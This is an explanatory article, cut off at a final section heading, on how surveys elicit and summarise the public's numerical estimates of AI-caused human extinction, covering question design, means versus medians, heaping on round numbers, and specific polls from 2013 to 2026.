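# The distribution of lay numerical estimates of AI-caused human extinction

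## What the surveys ask and how answers are summarised

Lay estimates of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are the answers members of the public give when asked in a survey for the percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. These respondents have no special knowledge of AI or forecasting. Researchers who worry about this outcome describe several ways it could happen: people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, someone could use AI to design a deadly pathogen, rival companies or armies could rush unsafe systems into use, or a careless developer could accidentally cause a disaster.

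In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards the research group Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the statement and asked them to estimate the risk as a percentage. The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%. The two differ because the answers are not spread smoothly around a middle value. Many people say 0% or 1%, others pick round numbers such as 10% or 50%, and a minority give very high figures.

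### The parts of a question

A numerical question about extinction specifies an event, an answer format and usually a deadline. In the Rethink Priorities poll, respondents gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Other surveys differ in one or more of these parts, which can change the answers considerably.

Extinction in the strict sense means that everybody dies, though researchers sometimes relax it slightly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on existential risks. Its question on AI extinction also counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about a much broader event: "human extinction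 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Someone who expects AI to leave humanity alive but powerless should therefore give a low answer to the strict question and a high one to the survey's broader question.

The 2022 tournament also asked about a catastrophe, meaning an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. An event at that threshold would kill about 800 million people and leave most of humanity alive. The tournament's superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range forecasts, gave a median of 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%. The choice of event can also affect how far apart two groups seem to be. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the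 tournament's figures for all causes combined in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The experts' figure for extinction was six times the superforecasters' (6% against 1%), but their figure for catastrophe was only about twice as high (20% against 9%).

Deadlines matter at least as much. The same superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The main question in the survey of AI researchers has no deadline. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. One added the words "within the next 100 years". Another narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the general version. One person could not consistently give both answers, because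 losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction. Different researchers answered the two versions, but the same gap appeared in the previous survey, so the wording probably contributes to it.

Some questions add a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard the general question from Grace and colleagues, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

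Surveys also differ in the format of their answers. An open-ended question lets respondents type any number. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an American survey from 2018, had people complete a sentence about "a ___ percent chance that humans will be wiped out in the next 50 years". Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", some with a description such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%. Ranges are quick to answer, but a person who thinks extinction is impossible and a person who puts it at 4% tick the same box. A YouGov poll on threats to humanity used words such as "somewhat concerned". Such words may suit respondents better than numbers, but they cannot be averaged, and a person may be concerned about something very unlikely.

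### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten people answer an open-ended question, and their answers, from smallest to largest, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 100.

The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, here 237 divided by 10, or 23.7%. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With an even number of answers, it is midway between the middle two, here 5 and 10, so the median is 7.5%. The *mode* is the most common answer, and this set has three modes (0, 1 and 50), which each occur twice.

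Changing one of the ten answers from 100 to 20 would lower the mean by eight points, to 15.7%, but leave the median at 7.5%. The median depends only on the middle of the ordered answers, and 20, like 100, lies above it.

A *percentile* marks a position in that order. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile and three quarters at or below the 75th, and the median is the 50th. In a set this small, the exact values depend on the method of calculation. Taking the medians of the lower and upper halves gives a 25th percentile of 1 and a 75th of 50. The distance between them, 49 points, is the *interquartile range*, which spans the middle half of the answers. Some papers give the two end points and others only the distance, so a reader who sees an interquartile range of 19% has to check which is meant.

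The *standard deviation* measures spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the mean, which for the ten answers is 31.5 points. Squaring gives distant answers great weight. The single answer of 100 accounts for 59% of the sum of squared distances, and replacing it with 20 lowers the standard deviation to 18.6. In bell-shaped data, such as people's heights, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Here that range would start at minus 7.8%, which is not a possible answer. For this reason, Rethink Priorities warned that a mean and a standard deviation are very unlikely to describe such percentages well, and recommended showing the whole distribution.

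The invented answers also show *heaping*, where answers cluster on a few values. Nobody said 7 or 23, although the format allowed it. Heaping can make the median less stable than is usually assumed. If the person who answered 5 had chosen 10, the median would have risen from 7.5% to 10%, while the mean would have risen only from 23.7% to 24.2%. In a large survey, the median more often stays the same when answers change, because hundreds of people give the same round number. Opinion can then shift a good deal before the median moves to the next common answer.

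Answer ranges also distort the results. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so "Under 5%" became 2.5% and 5–20% became 12.5%. Doing the same to the ten invented answers would raise their median from 7.5% to 12.5%.

### Why the mean ends up above the median

When most answers lie near 0 on a scale that ends at 100, a few high answers can pull the mean above the median. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it. For example, if 49 people out of a hundred say 0%, 48 say 5% and three say 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 5.4%. The mean is higher because the three answers of 100% are further above the median, in total, than the 49 answers of 0% are below it.

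The mean can also be lower than the median. If those three people had said 5 instead of 100, the median would still be 5% and the mean would be only 2.55%. But this requires that almost nobody give a high answer, which does not happen in surveys of the public. In questions about dates, very late answers can likewise pull the mean above the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which experts chose the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, from a list running from 2012 to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, a gap the paper attributes to outliers being possible only towards later years.

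Any group in which most people give low estimates and a minority give much higher ones will have a mean above its median. So this pattern is not a sign that respondents misunderstood the question or that the high answers are insincere.

Writers often say that such answers have a "heavy tail", meaning only that a minority of them lie far above the median. "Upper tail" is a safer name for that minority, because "heavy tail" has a stricter meaning in probability theory. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the value grows without limit. City sizes and large fortunes are common examples. Survey percentages cannot meet this definition because they stop at 100. Some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite theoretical mean, whereas answers between 0 and 100 always have a finite mean and a standard deviation of at most 50.

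### Very small chances

On a linear percent axis ten centimetres long, an answer of 1% (one in a hundred) lies one millimetre from 0. An answer of 0.0001% (one in a million) lies a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from 0, too close for a reader to see the gap. The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, or four *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten).

A *logarithmic scale* gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10% or from 10% to 100%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that a logarithmic scale is more practical because it needs only four levels, whereas a linear scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 needs about a thousand.

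*Odds* express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. People also call "1 in 20" odds, but it is a probability of 5%, and the corresponding odds are 1 to 19. For rare events, the probability and the odds are nearly equal.

| Percent | 1-in-X | Odds | Logarithm (base 10) of the percent figure |
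|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −2 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −4 |

The logarithm of the odds treats both ends of the scale alike, so 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%. But neither logarithm is defined for an answer of 0, and the logarithm of the odds is also undefined at 100. Three of the ten invented answers could not be placed on a log-odds scale. Researchers must choose whether to drop such answers, replace them with some small or large number, or plot them at the edge of the scale. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, plots AI researchers' answers on a logarithmic axis and places all answers of 0.1% or less, including zeros, at the bottom.

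The mean and median barely reflect differences between very small estimates. If the two people who answered 1% had meant 0.0001%, the mean of the ten answers would fall from 23.7% to 23.5% and the median would stay the same. Respondents may also find such differences hard to express. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns that some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Karger, whose institute has worked on the problem more than most, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

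### A public mean beside an expert median

News reports seldom explain which summary statistic they quote. The survey of AI researchers had a median answer of 5%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented this figure as the profession's collective view, and IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* wrongly called it the "mean prediction". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey but correctly reported that half of the respondents had answered 5% or more.

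Comparing one group's mean with another group's median can seriously mislead readers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers and the public the same questions about when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. For the year 2025, the public's mean probability was 13.0% and the researchers' was 10.9%. The medians were 1.8% and 1.1%. The two groups are close on either measure. But comparing the public's mean with the researchers' median would make the public's estimate look nearly twelve times as high as the researchers', and the opposite pairing would make the researchers' estimate look six times as high as the public's.

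Comparing a mean with a median also overstates the gap between the public and researchers on extinction. The American public's mean of 26% is about five times the researchers' median of 5%, but the public's median of 15% is only three times as high. The difference in wording does not obviously explain the remaining gap, since the researchers' question covered more outcomes and set no deadline, which should have raised their answers.

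## A 2018 American survey on human extinction, and two before it

Few surveys report how many people gave each answer, and the mean and median alone don't show how heavily answers cluster on particular numbers. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports some of these counts. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause and were not asked about AI. Their figures are therefore not estimates of AI risk, but they show in unusual detail how members of the public answer this kind of question.

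The author, then an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran the survey on 24 July 2018. The respondents were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They typed in the percentage chance of human extinction within the next 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three questions in random order. Some read that humans would "go extinct" and others that they would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference. The form accepted numbers above 100, and the author dropped everyone who entered one, which left 395 people with a median age of 36.

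| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 0 | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Answered between 0 and 1 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Answered 1 | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Answered above 1 but below 50 | 36% | 51% | 51% |
| Answered 50 or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |

For the next 50 years, more than half of respondents typed 0 or 1, and only one in twenty typed a number in between, although the text box accepted decimals. The author suspected that many of those who typed 0 had rounded to the nearest whole percent.

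The median of the 395 answers is the 198th in order of size, which is 1%. The first 134 answers are 0%, about 20 more fall between 0% and 1%, and the answers of 1% run from roughly the 155th place to the 229th. About 44 people would have had to replace their 1% with a smaller number to bring the median below 1%.

The mean depends heavily on a different group, the 6% who answered 50 or more. They would contribute 3 of its 8 points if they had all answered 50 (6% of 50), and 6 points if they had all answered 100. The 58% who answered 1 or less contribute about a fifth of a point in total. High answers matter even more at the longer horizons, where they contribute at least 6.5 of the 16 points for 100 years and at least 15 of the 29 for 500 years.

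The author did not publish the share who answered exactly 50, which would be useful to know because some people may answer 50 to mean that they have no idea. For the 500-year horizon, the most common answer was 10, given by 48 people, or fewer than one in eight.

### Whether the three medians fit together

A constant risk of 5% per century would mean a chance of about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The medians for 100 and 500 years are close to these figures, but the 50-year median of 1% is well below them. One reader of the survey noticed that the answers imply much more risk in the second half of the coming century than in the first, and guessed that this came from people's habits with numbers. That is plausible, since hardly anyone enters a figure like 2.5%. But respondents may also have believed that the danger will grow, and group medians need not match any one person's view.

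Another reader asked whether people who answer all three questions adjust their answers to look reasonable together. The question order was random, so the author could have tested this by comparing only the first answer each person gave, but did not report doing so.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) later found an American median of 5% for extinction this century, which gives the 100-year figure some support. But because people tend to give round numbers, the two medians could match even if opinion differed between the samples.

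### Confident answers to an unfamiliar question

After each estimate, respondents to the 2018 survey rated their confidence on a slider from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). The median rating was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500 years, and the most common rating was 100 for all three. The high confidence surprised the author, who had interviewed a few people beforehand and found them very uncertain. It also seems inconsistent with the comments of 49 respondents (12% of the sample), who wrote in the feedback box at the end that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Nobody had asked them about this, so the true number was probably higher.

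A reader commenting on the survey suggested how respondents could report high confidence in an answer of 1% without having worked out that figure. If experts put a risk at one in a million, a respondent who broadly agrees but does not remember the number might type 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. The respondent might then report great confidence, meaning confidence that the event is very unlikely. The commenter advised against taking stated probabilities literally, especially near the ends of the scale, unless the respondents are unusually good with numbers.

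The confidence ratings fit this account, since they were highest for the 50-year question, where most answers were 1 or less. But people may instead find the near future easier to predict, as the author assumed. Comparing the ratings of respondents who typed 1 and those who typed 20 would help decide between the two explanations, but the author published ratings only for the whole sample. If the commenter is right, a median of 1% could be several orders of magnitude higher than what the typical respondent would say after some practice with small probabilities.

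The estimates were also only weakly correlated with respondents' ratings of how much the government should prioritise preventing extinction. The correlation was 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the time horizon, so differences in the estimates account for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings. Part of the reason may be that people can think extinction likely and still doubt that a government could prevent it.

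### Greenberg's list of 18 options

In the conference talk *Social science as a lens on effective charity*, Greenberg (2017) had already presented several surveys of Mechanical Turk workers about human extinction within 50 years. Respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%, instead of typing a number.

According to *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, the median in the first survey was 1 in 10 million. Greenberg then repeated the survey three times and got higher medians, up to 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times the first. According to the report on the 2018 survey, the wording was the same in the lowest and highest cases, and each sample had more than 200 people. The report gives the lowest median as 0.00001% in one place and 0.0001% in another. The first figure is correct, since it equals 1 in 10 million.

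A small change in opinion can produce a gap like this. If 101 people choose from such a list, the median is the 51st answer in order of size. Suppose 48 of them choose 1 in 10 million, two choose something between that and 1%, and 51 choose 1% or more. The median is then 1%. If three people switch from 1% to 1 in 10 million, the bottom group grows to 51 and the median falls to 1 in 10 million, but the mean falls by only 0.03 percentage points. The many answers of 1 kept the 2018 median from jumping this way, but when few answers lie near the middle of the ranking, a few people can move the median from one cluster to the next.

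Few of Greenberg's respondents gave mid-range estimates. In every sample, over 30% put the chance of extinction below 1 in 10 million. In the sample with the highest median, 39% put it below 1 in 10,000. Fewer than 20% of that sample therefore gave answers between 1 in 10 million and the median, which was five orders of magnitude higher.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the samples. At least half of the respondents in the first survey chose 1 in 10 million or less, compared with at most 39% in the sample with the highest median, a gap of at least 11 points. If two random samples of 200 people came from the same population, their shares would differ by at least 10 points about one time in twenty. Greenberg ran four surveys, and a gap that large is more common between the highest and lowest of four results.

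The means ranged from 11% to 18%, a difference of seven percentage points, while the medians differed by less than one point. The medians varied far more in relative terms, but that matters only to someone who cares about orders of magnitude.

80,000 Hours took the low choices as evidence that many people underestimate the danger. Astronomers put the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid will hit the Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million for extinction from all causes over 50 years is probably too low. But this reasoning assumes that people meant their choices literally. A person who picks 1 in 10 million from a list may mean "very unlikely", just as a person who types 1% may. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the article's notes that people are very bad at estimating tiny probabilities and that surveys like these give unstable results.

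Greenberg also tested the effect of a time limit. An earlier American survey had asked about the chance of extinction from climate change without specifying a period, and the median answer was around 1 in 3. Greenberg asked the same question and got a similar figure, but the median fell to 1% when the question was about the next 50 years. 80,000 Hours reports a median of 75% in one survey that asked about extinction from any cause with no time limit, which is reasonable if respondents assumed that humanity must end eventually.

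### What a list changes

People seldom give an answer such as 0.00001% unless they see it on a list. In the 2018 survey, 5% of respondents typed a percentage between 0 and 1 for the next 50 years, while over 30% of Greenberg's respondents chose something below 1 in 10 million. Most of the latter may resemble the 2018 respondents who typed 0, about a third of the sample, who would probably have chosen one of the smallest options on Greenberg's list. A list with many small options can also attract people who would otherwise have typed 1. If enough of them choose a smaller option, the median drops from 1% by several orders of magnitude.

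Greenberg's format may also have affected answers at the top of the scale. Between 11% and 18% of his respondents chose 50% or more, compared with 6% in the 2018 survey, although both researchers used Mechanical Turk and asked about a 50-year period. People with no clear opinion may pick an option far from the bottom of a list, but none of these surveys tested that explanation.

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, gave respondents no option below 1 in 100. In January and February 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas for age, sex and region. Respondents rated how likely it was that humans would be wiped out in the next 100 years on an 11-point scale that labelled each point with words and odds. The three lowest points were "No chance, almost no chance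 (1 in 100)", "very slight possibility" (1 in 10) and "slight possibility" (2 in 10).

On this scale, 24% of respondents chose 50% or more, and 10% chose 70% or more. The mean corresponded to about 25%. Randle and Eckersley did not report a median, but only 39% of respondents chose 30% or more, so the median was at most 20%, again lower than the mean.

The scale would have distorted the 2018 answers. The median for 100 years was 5%, but someone who believes 5% has to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 on this scale. Depending on which they chose, the same opinions would have produced a median of 1% or 10%. The scale's minimum of 1% would have had little effect on the mean, since recording the 20% of respondents who typed 0 as 1% adds only 0.2 points. The scale's verbal labels could have had a larger effect, because someone who thinks of extinction as a slight possibility and ignores the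 odds would be recorded as estimating 20%.

Among the Americans, 30% chose 50% or more, compared with 13% of the 2018 respondents for the same period. The samples differed as well as the formats, so the format may not explain the whole gap. In an interview (Wiblin, 2017, *Spencer Greenberg on speeding up social science 10-fold*), Greenberg described Mechanical Turk workers as younger and more comfortable with technology than the general public. But age should have pushed the 2018 answers up, since 28% of the youngest group in the four-country survey chose 50% or more, compared with 14% of the oldest. Education made no significant difference. The list of options is a more likely cause, although five years had also passed between the two surveys.

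The high answers in 2013 reflected more than carelessness. Of the people who chose 50% or more, 58% agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29% of everyone else. They were also more likely to agree that the future looks grim and that people should look after themselves and those they love (60% against 44%). They weren't simply agreeing with everything, because the two groups agreed about as often that the world needs to transform its way of life (77% and 78%). Randle and Eckersley concluded that the answers probably expressed general fear and uncertainty about the future more than a considered assessment of particular risks. On that reading, the upper tail contains sincere answers, but the percentages are a poor guide to how likely these people would think extinction was if they considered each cause separately.

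## The 2023 American poll with a mean of 26% and a median of 15%

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about extinction from AI specifically. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, respondents gave the probability that the development of AI will lead to humanity's extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities reported a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of respondents put the chance at exactly 0.

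Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 people and used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered. These figures come from that model, which can hide heaping at round numbers in the raw answers.

### From the sample to the population

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and received £0.60 for about four minutes. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with strong views on AI had no special reason to join. Respondents also read the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction from AI, which may have made extinction seem more plausible if they read it before giving their estimates.

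Prolific users are not a random sample of Americans, so Rethink Priorities adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. The researchers first estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Many combinations of these traits had few or no people in the sample of 2,407, so the model estimated their answers partly from those of similar groups. The researchers then weighted each group's estimated answer by the group's share of the adult population, using census data.

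Suppose that people under 40 give a mean of 30% and older people give a mean of 20%. If 75% of the sample is under 40, the raw mean is 27.5%. If only 40% of all adults are under 40, the corrected mean is 24%.

Views on this subject do seem to vary with age. In a YouGov poll from April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. But the correction cannot remove differences that the model leaves out. For instance, people who sign up for online surveys may know more about AI than others of the same age and education. Rethink Priorities checked one such difference by reweighting the sample for how often people use the internet, and the results barely changed. No online poll reaches the roughly 7% of American adults who never use the internet.

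Models of this kind often describe the answers with a smooth curve. For a question in an earlier poll, Rethink Priorities fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 100%. Such a curve assigns no probability to any single value, so it cannot represent 13% of people answering exactly 0. In June, Rethink Priorities estimated the zeros with a separate model, probably because the main one had the same limitation.

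If the reported 1% is the peak of a smooth curve, it may not be the number that people typed most often. More than 13% of people would have had to type 1 for it to be more common than 0, and Rethink Priorities does not report how many did. In the 2018 survey on extinction from any cause, 0 was much more common than 1 for both the 50-year and the 100-year periods. Smoothing may also have affected the median. People who type their own percentages probably choose 10 and 20 more often than 15, so the median of the raw answers could have been 10% or 20%.

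The written report mentions no spike at 50% and does not give the number of people who answered 50%. The lack of a mention is only weak evidence that there was no spike, since a smooth curve would spread those answers over the surrounding values.

### What the upper half must have answered

The mean and median together imply that the upper half of the population gave an average answer between 37% and 52%. If *L* is the average answer in the lower half and *U* is the average in the upper half, the overall mean is halfway between them, so *L* + *U* = 2 × 26% = 52%. Nobody in the lower half answered more than 15%, so *L* is between 0% and 15%, which puts *U* between 37% and 52%.

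The answers of 0 narrow the possible range of *L* and *U*. If 13% of all people said 0, they make up 26% of the lower half. Everyone else in that half said at most 15, so *L* would be at most 11.1 and *U* at least 40.9.

These limits leave open how the high answers were spread. Suppose the lower half averaged 5%, so that the upper half averaged 47%. Here are three ways this could happen:

| Answers in the upper half | What they would mean |
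|---|---|
| Everyone says about 47% | Nobody is certain of extinction |
| 40% of the population says 50% and 10% says 35% | Most of the upper half may be expressing uncertainty |
| 31% of the population says 15% and 19% says 100% | Nearly one adult in five is certain of extinction |

All three fit a mean of about 26% and a median of about 15%. To tell them apart, readers need the whole distribution, unsmoothed. Rethink Priorities advised pollsters to show the whole distribution, but later accounts gave less detail than the original report. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gave the mean, the median and the most common answer. Its 2024 report on British opinion left out the mean, and the list by AI Impacts has only the median.

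The June median of 15% is three times the 5% that both the 2018 survey and Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from any cause. This is surprising because one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Different people took the surveys, so the results could differ without anyone contradicting themselves. Naming a cause may also make extinction easier to imagine. In its April poll, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

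### Words in April, numbers in June

In April, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults from the same website (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Respondents chose words to describe how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. For 10 years, 66% chose "not at all likely" and 9% chose at least "moderately likely". For 50 years, 22% chose at least "moderately likely".

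The June report quotes the 66% from April without mentioning the ten-year limit. Two thirds of Americans dismissed the risk in April and the mean estimate was 26% in June, so a reader could easily conclude that asking for numbers instead of words had transformed public opinion.

Some of that contrast comes from the deadline. Moving it from 10 to 50 years, with the same respondents and the same kind of answers, raised the share choosing "moderately likely" or more by 13 points, or about three points per decade. At that pace, the share for 2100 would be about 31%, but this projection is rough because the share need not grow steadily. In June, half of adults gave an estimate of 15% or more. The two results are compatible if many people would call a chance "moderately likely" only when it is well above 15%.

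The low answers are also compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 1% may call it "not at all likely" but would not type 0. The April and June polls therefore don't clearly measure the effect of format. To measure it, Rethink Priorities would have had to ask about the same deadline in both formats and randomly assign each respondent to one of them.

To check whether people were hiding their views, Elsey and Moss also asked respondents what share of Americans would consider extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit their own fears, but people may also overestimate how worried others are. Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and warned that such questions may elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot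 when asked about an unfamiliar subject.

### The same question with a list of odds

A third poll from that spring is better for comparing formats because its deadline was close to the June poll's. In March 2023, the polling company Public First (2023) asked 2,052 American adults about the risk that an advanced AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years. Respondents chose from six options or said they did not know.

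| Option | All respondents | Those who gave an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Don't know | 28% | |

The period was about 23 years longer than in the June poll, which should have raised the estimates. Yet the median among those who gave an estimate was only 1%, compared with 15% in June. The mean depends on what people meant by "over 1 in 2", but it must lie between about 12% and 17%, roughly half the June mean.

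The median of 1% is sensitive to small changes in the sample. About 48% of those who gave an estimate chose 1 in 1,000 or less. If another 2 or 3% had done so, the median would have fallen to 1 in 1,000. Samples of this size can easily differ by that much by chance.

The list probably lowered the answers by making 1 in 10,000 an easy choice. But the "don't know" option may matter just as much. Rethink Priorities reports no such answers to its percentage question, and someone with no opinion who has to enter a number may enter 50. If the 28% who told Public First that they did not know had all said 50% instead, the median would rise from 1% to 10% and the mean from about 14% to 24% (counting "over 1 in 2" as 75%), close to the June results. Nobody knows what those people would have entered, but the treatment of people without an opinion could account for most of the gap.

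The company's report on the results, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), wrongly states that 26% of those who expressed an opinion put the risk at 10% or more. That figure is the share of all respondents, including those who did not know. Among people who gave an estimate, the share was about 37%. The report's summary gives 19% as the figure for what it calls "just over a quarter" of people.

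Public First also asked people who had chosen a chance below 1 in 100 why they had done so. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. This is a reason to rank AI below other dangers, but it does not explain why the chance should be below 1%, so many respondents may have used the low options to express a ranking. Another 39% said the idea sounded like science fiction, only 9% said they did not expect advanced AI within a hundred years, and 4% said they had chosen their answer by mistake.

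AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) attributes the difference between the median of 1% and the June median of 15% to framing. It argues that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15% because people consider several other risks bigger. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 42% of people picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 4% picked AI, the lowest share among the five named causes.

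If five independent causes each had a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100, the chance of at least one doing so would be 56%. Few people give such a high figure when asked about extinction from any cause, so the objection has some force. But it shows only that people's answers are inconsistent. Someone can rank nuclear war above AI by giving it 30% and still give AI 15%. When people pick only one top cause, their second choices also go unrecorded, and many might put AI second. The ranking is a reason to doubt that 15% is the public's considered belief, but it cannot establish the right figure.

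### Polls that give only a share

Most headlines about public fear of AI rely on polls in which respondents give no numerical estimate. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race, without specifying a time frame. Of these, 44% called it at least somewhat likely and 10% called it impossible. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said extinction because of AI was likely.

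The 27% is a share of voters, while the similar figure of 26% from June 2023 is a mean probability. The word "could" in the headline is also much weaker than "likely". In the 2023 poll, everyone except the 13% who answered 0 thought that AI could end humanity, in the sense that they gave it some chance.

The share of voters who answered "likely" does not determine the average probability that voters had in mind. Suppose every voter used "likely" to mean a chance above 50%. If the 27% all thought the chance was just above 50% and everyone else thought it was 0%, the mean would be about 13.5%. If the 27% were certain and everyone else thought the chance was 50%, the mean would be 63.5%. The median could be anything from 0% to 50%. Voters do not share a single threshold, so the possible range is wider still.

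The Argument's poll gives some indication of how seriously people meant their answers. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% considered extinction likely without naming it. About 2% did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who considered extinction likely. That group was therefore hardly more inclined than other voters to name AI as a top issue, although rounding makes this comparison imprecise. These voters may still sincerely expect extinction but care more about problems that affect them now.

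Some researchers print numbers beside verbal answers to define them. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for an earlier American survey by a research organisation that studies AI governance, defines "somewhat likely" as a chance of 60–80%. If this scale applied to YouGov's results, the 44% who called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely would all have meant 60% or more, and they alone would bring the mean to at least 26%. That matches the June mean almost exactly, which makes the conversion look sound.

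The 60% assumption fails when applied to the other dangers in the same poll. YouGov found that 70% of people considered nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 36% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. If each of these people meant a probability of at least 60%, the mean probabilities would be at least 42%, 22% and 15%. Together with AI, they add up to about 105%. Humanity can end only once, so the chances of separate causes cannot total more than 100%. A few scenarios are counted twice, such as an AI launching nuclear weapons, but the total also leaves out pandemics, climate change, asteroids and acts of God. Many respondents must have meant less than 60% by "somewhat likely", or judged each danger without thinking about the rest, and in either case the agreement with the June mean is a coincidence.

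Naming AI as a likely cause of extinction also doesn't show how probable a person thinks it is, as Rethink Priorities noted. When it asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to list the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, an estimated 9% of the public would have mentioned AI. YouGov had found 17% when it gave British respondents a list of causes to choose from. People may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves.

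More recent polls still often use verbal answers instead of numerical estimates. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 61% of whom said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can consistently call both AI destroying humanity and AI never surpassing human intelligence "somewhat likely" if the phrase means only that neither would be a great surprise.

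## Experiments on what people mean when they answer 50%

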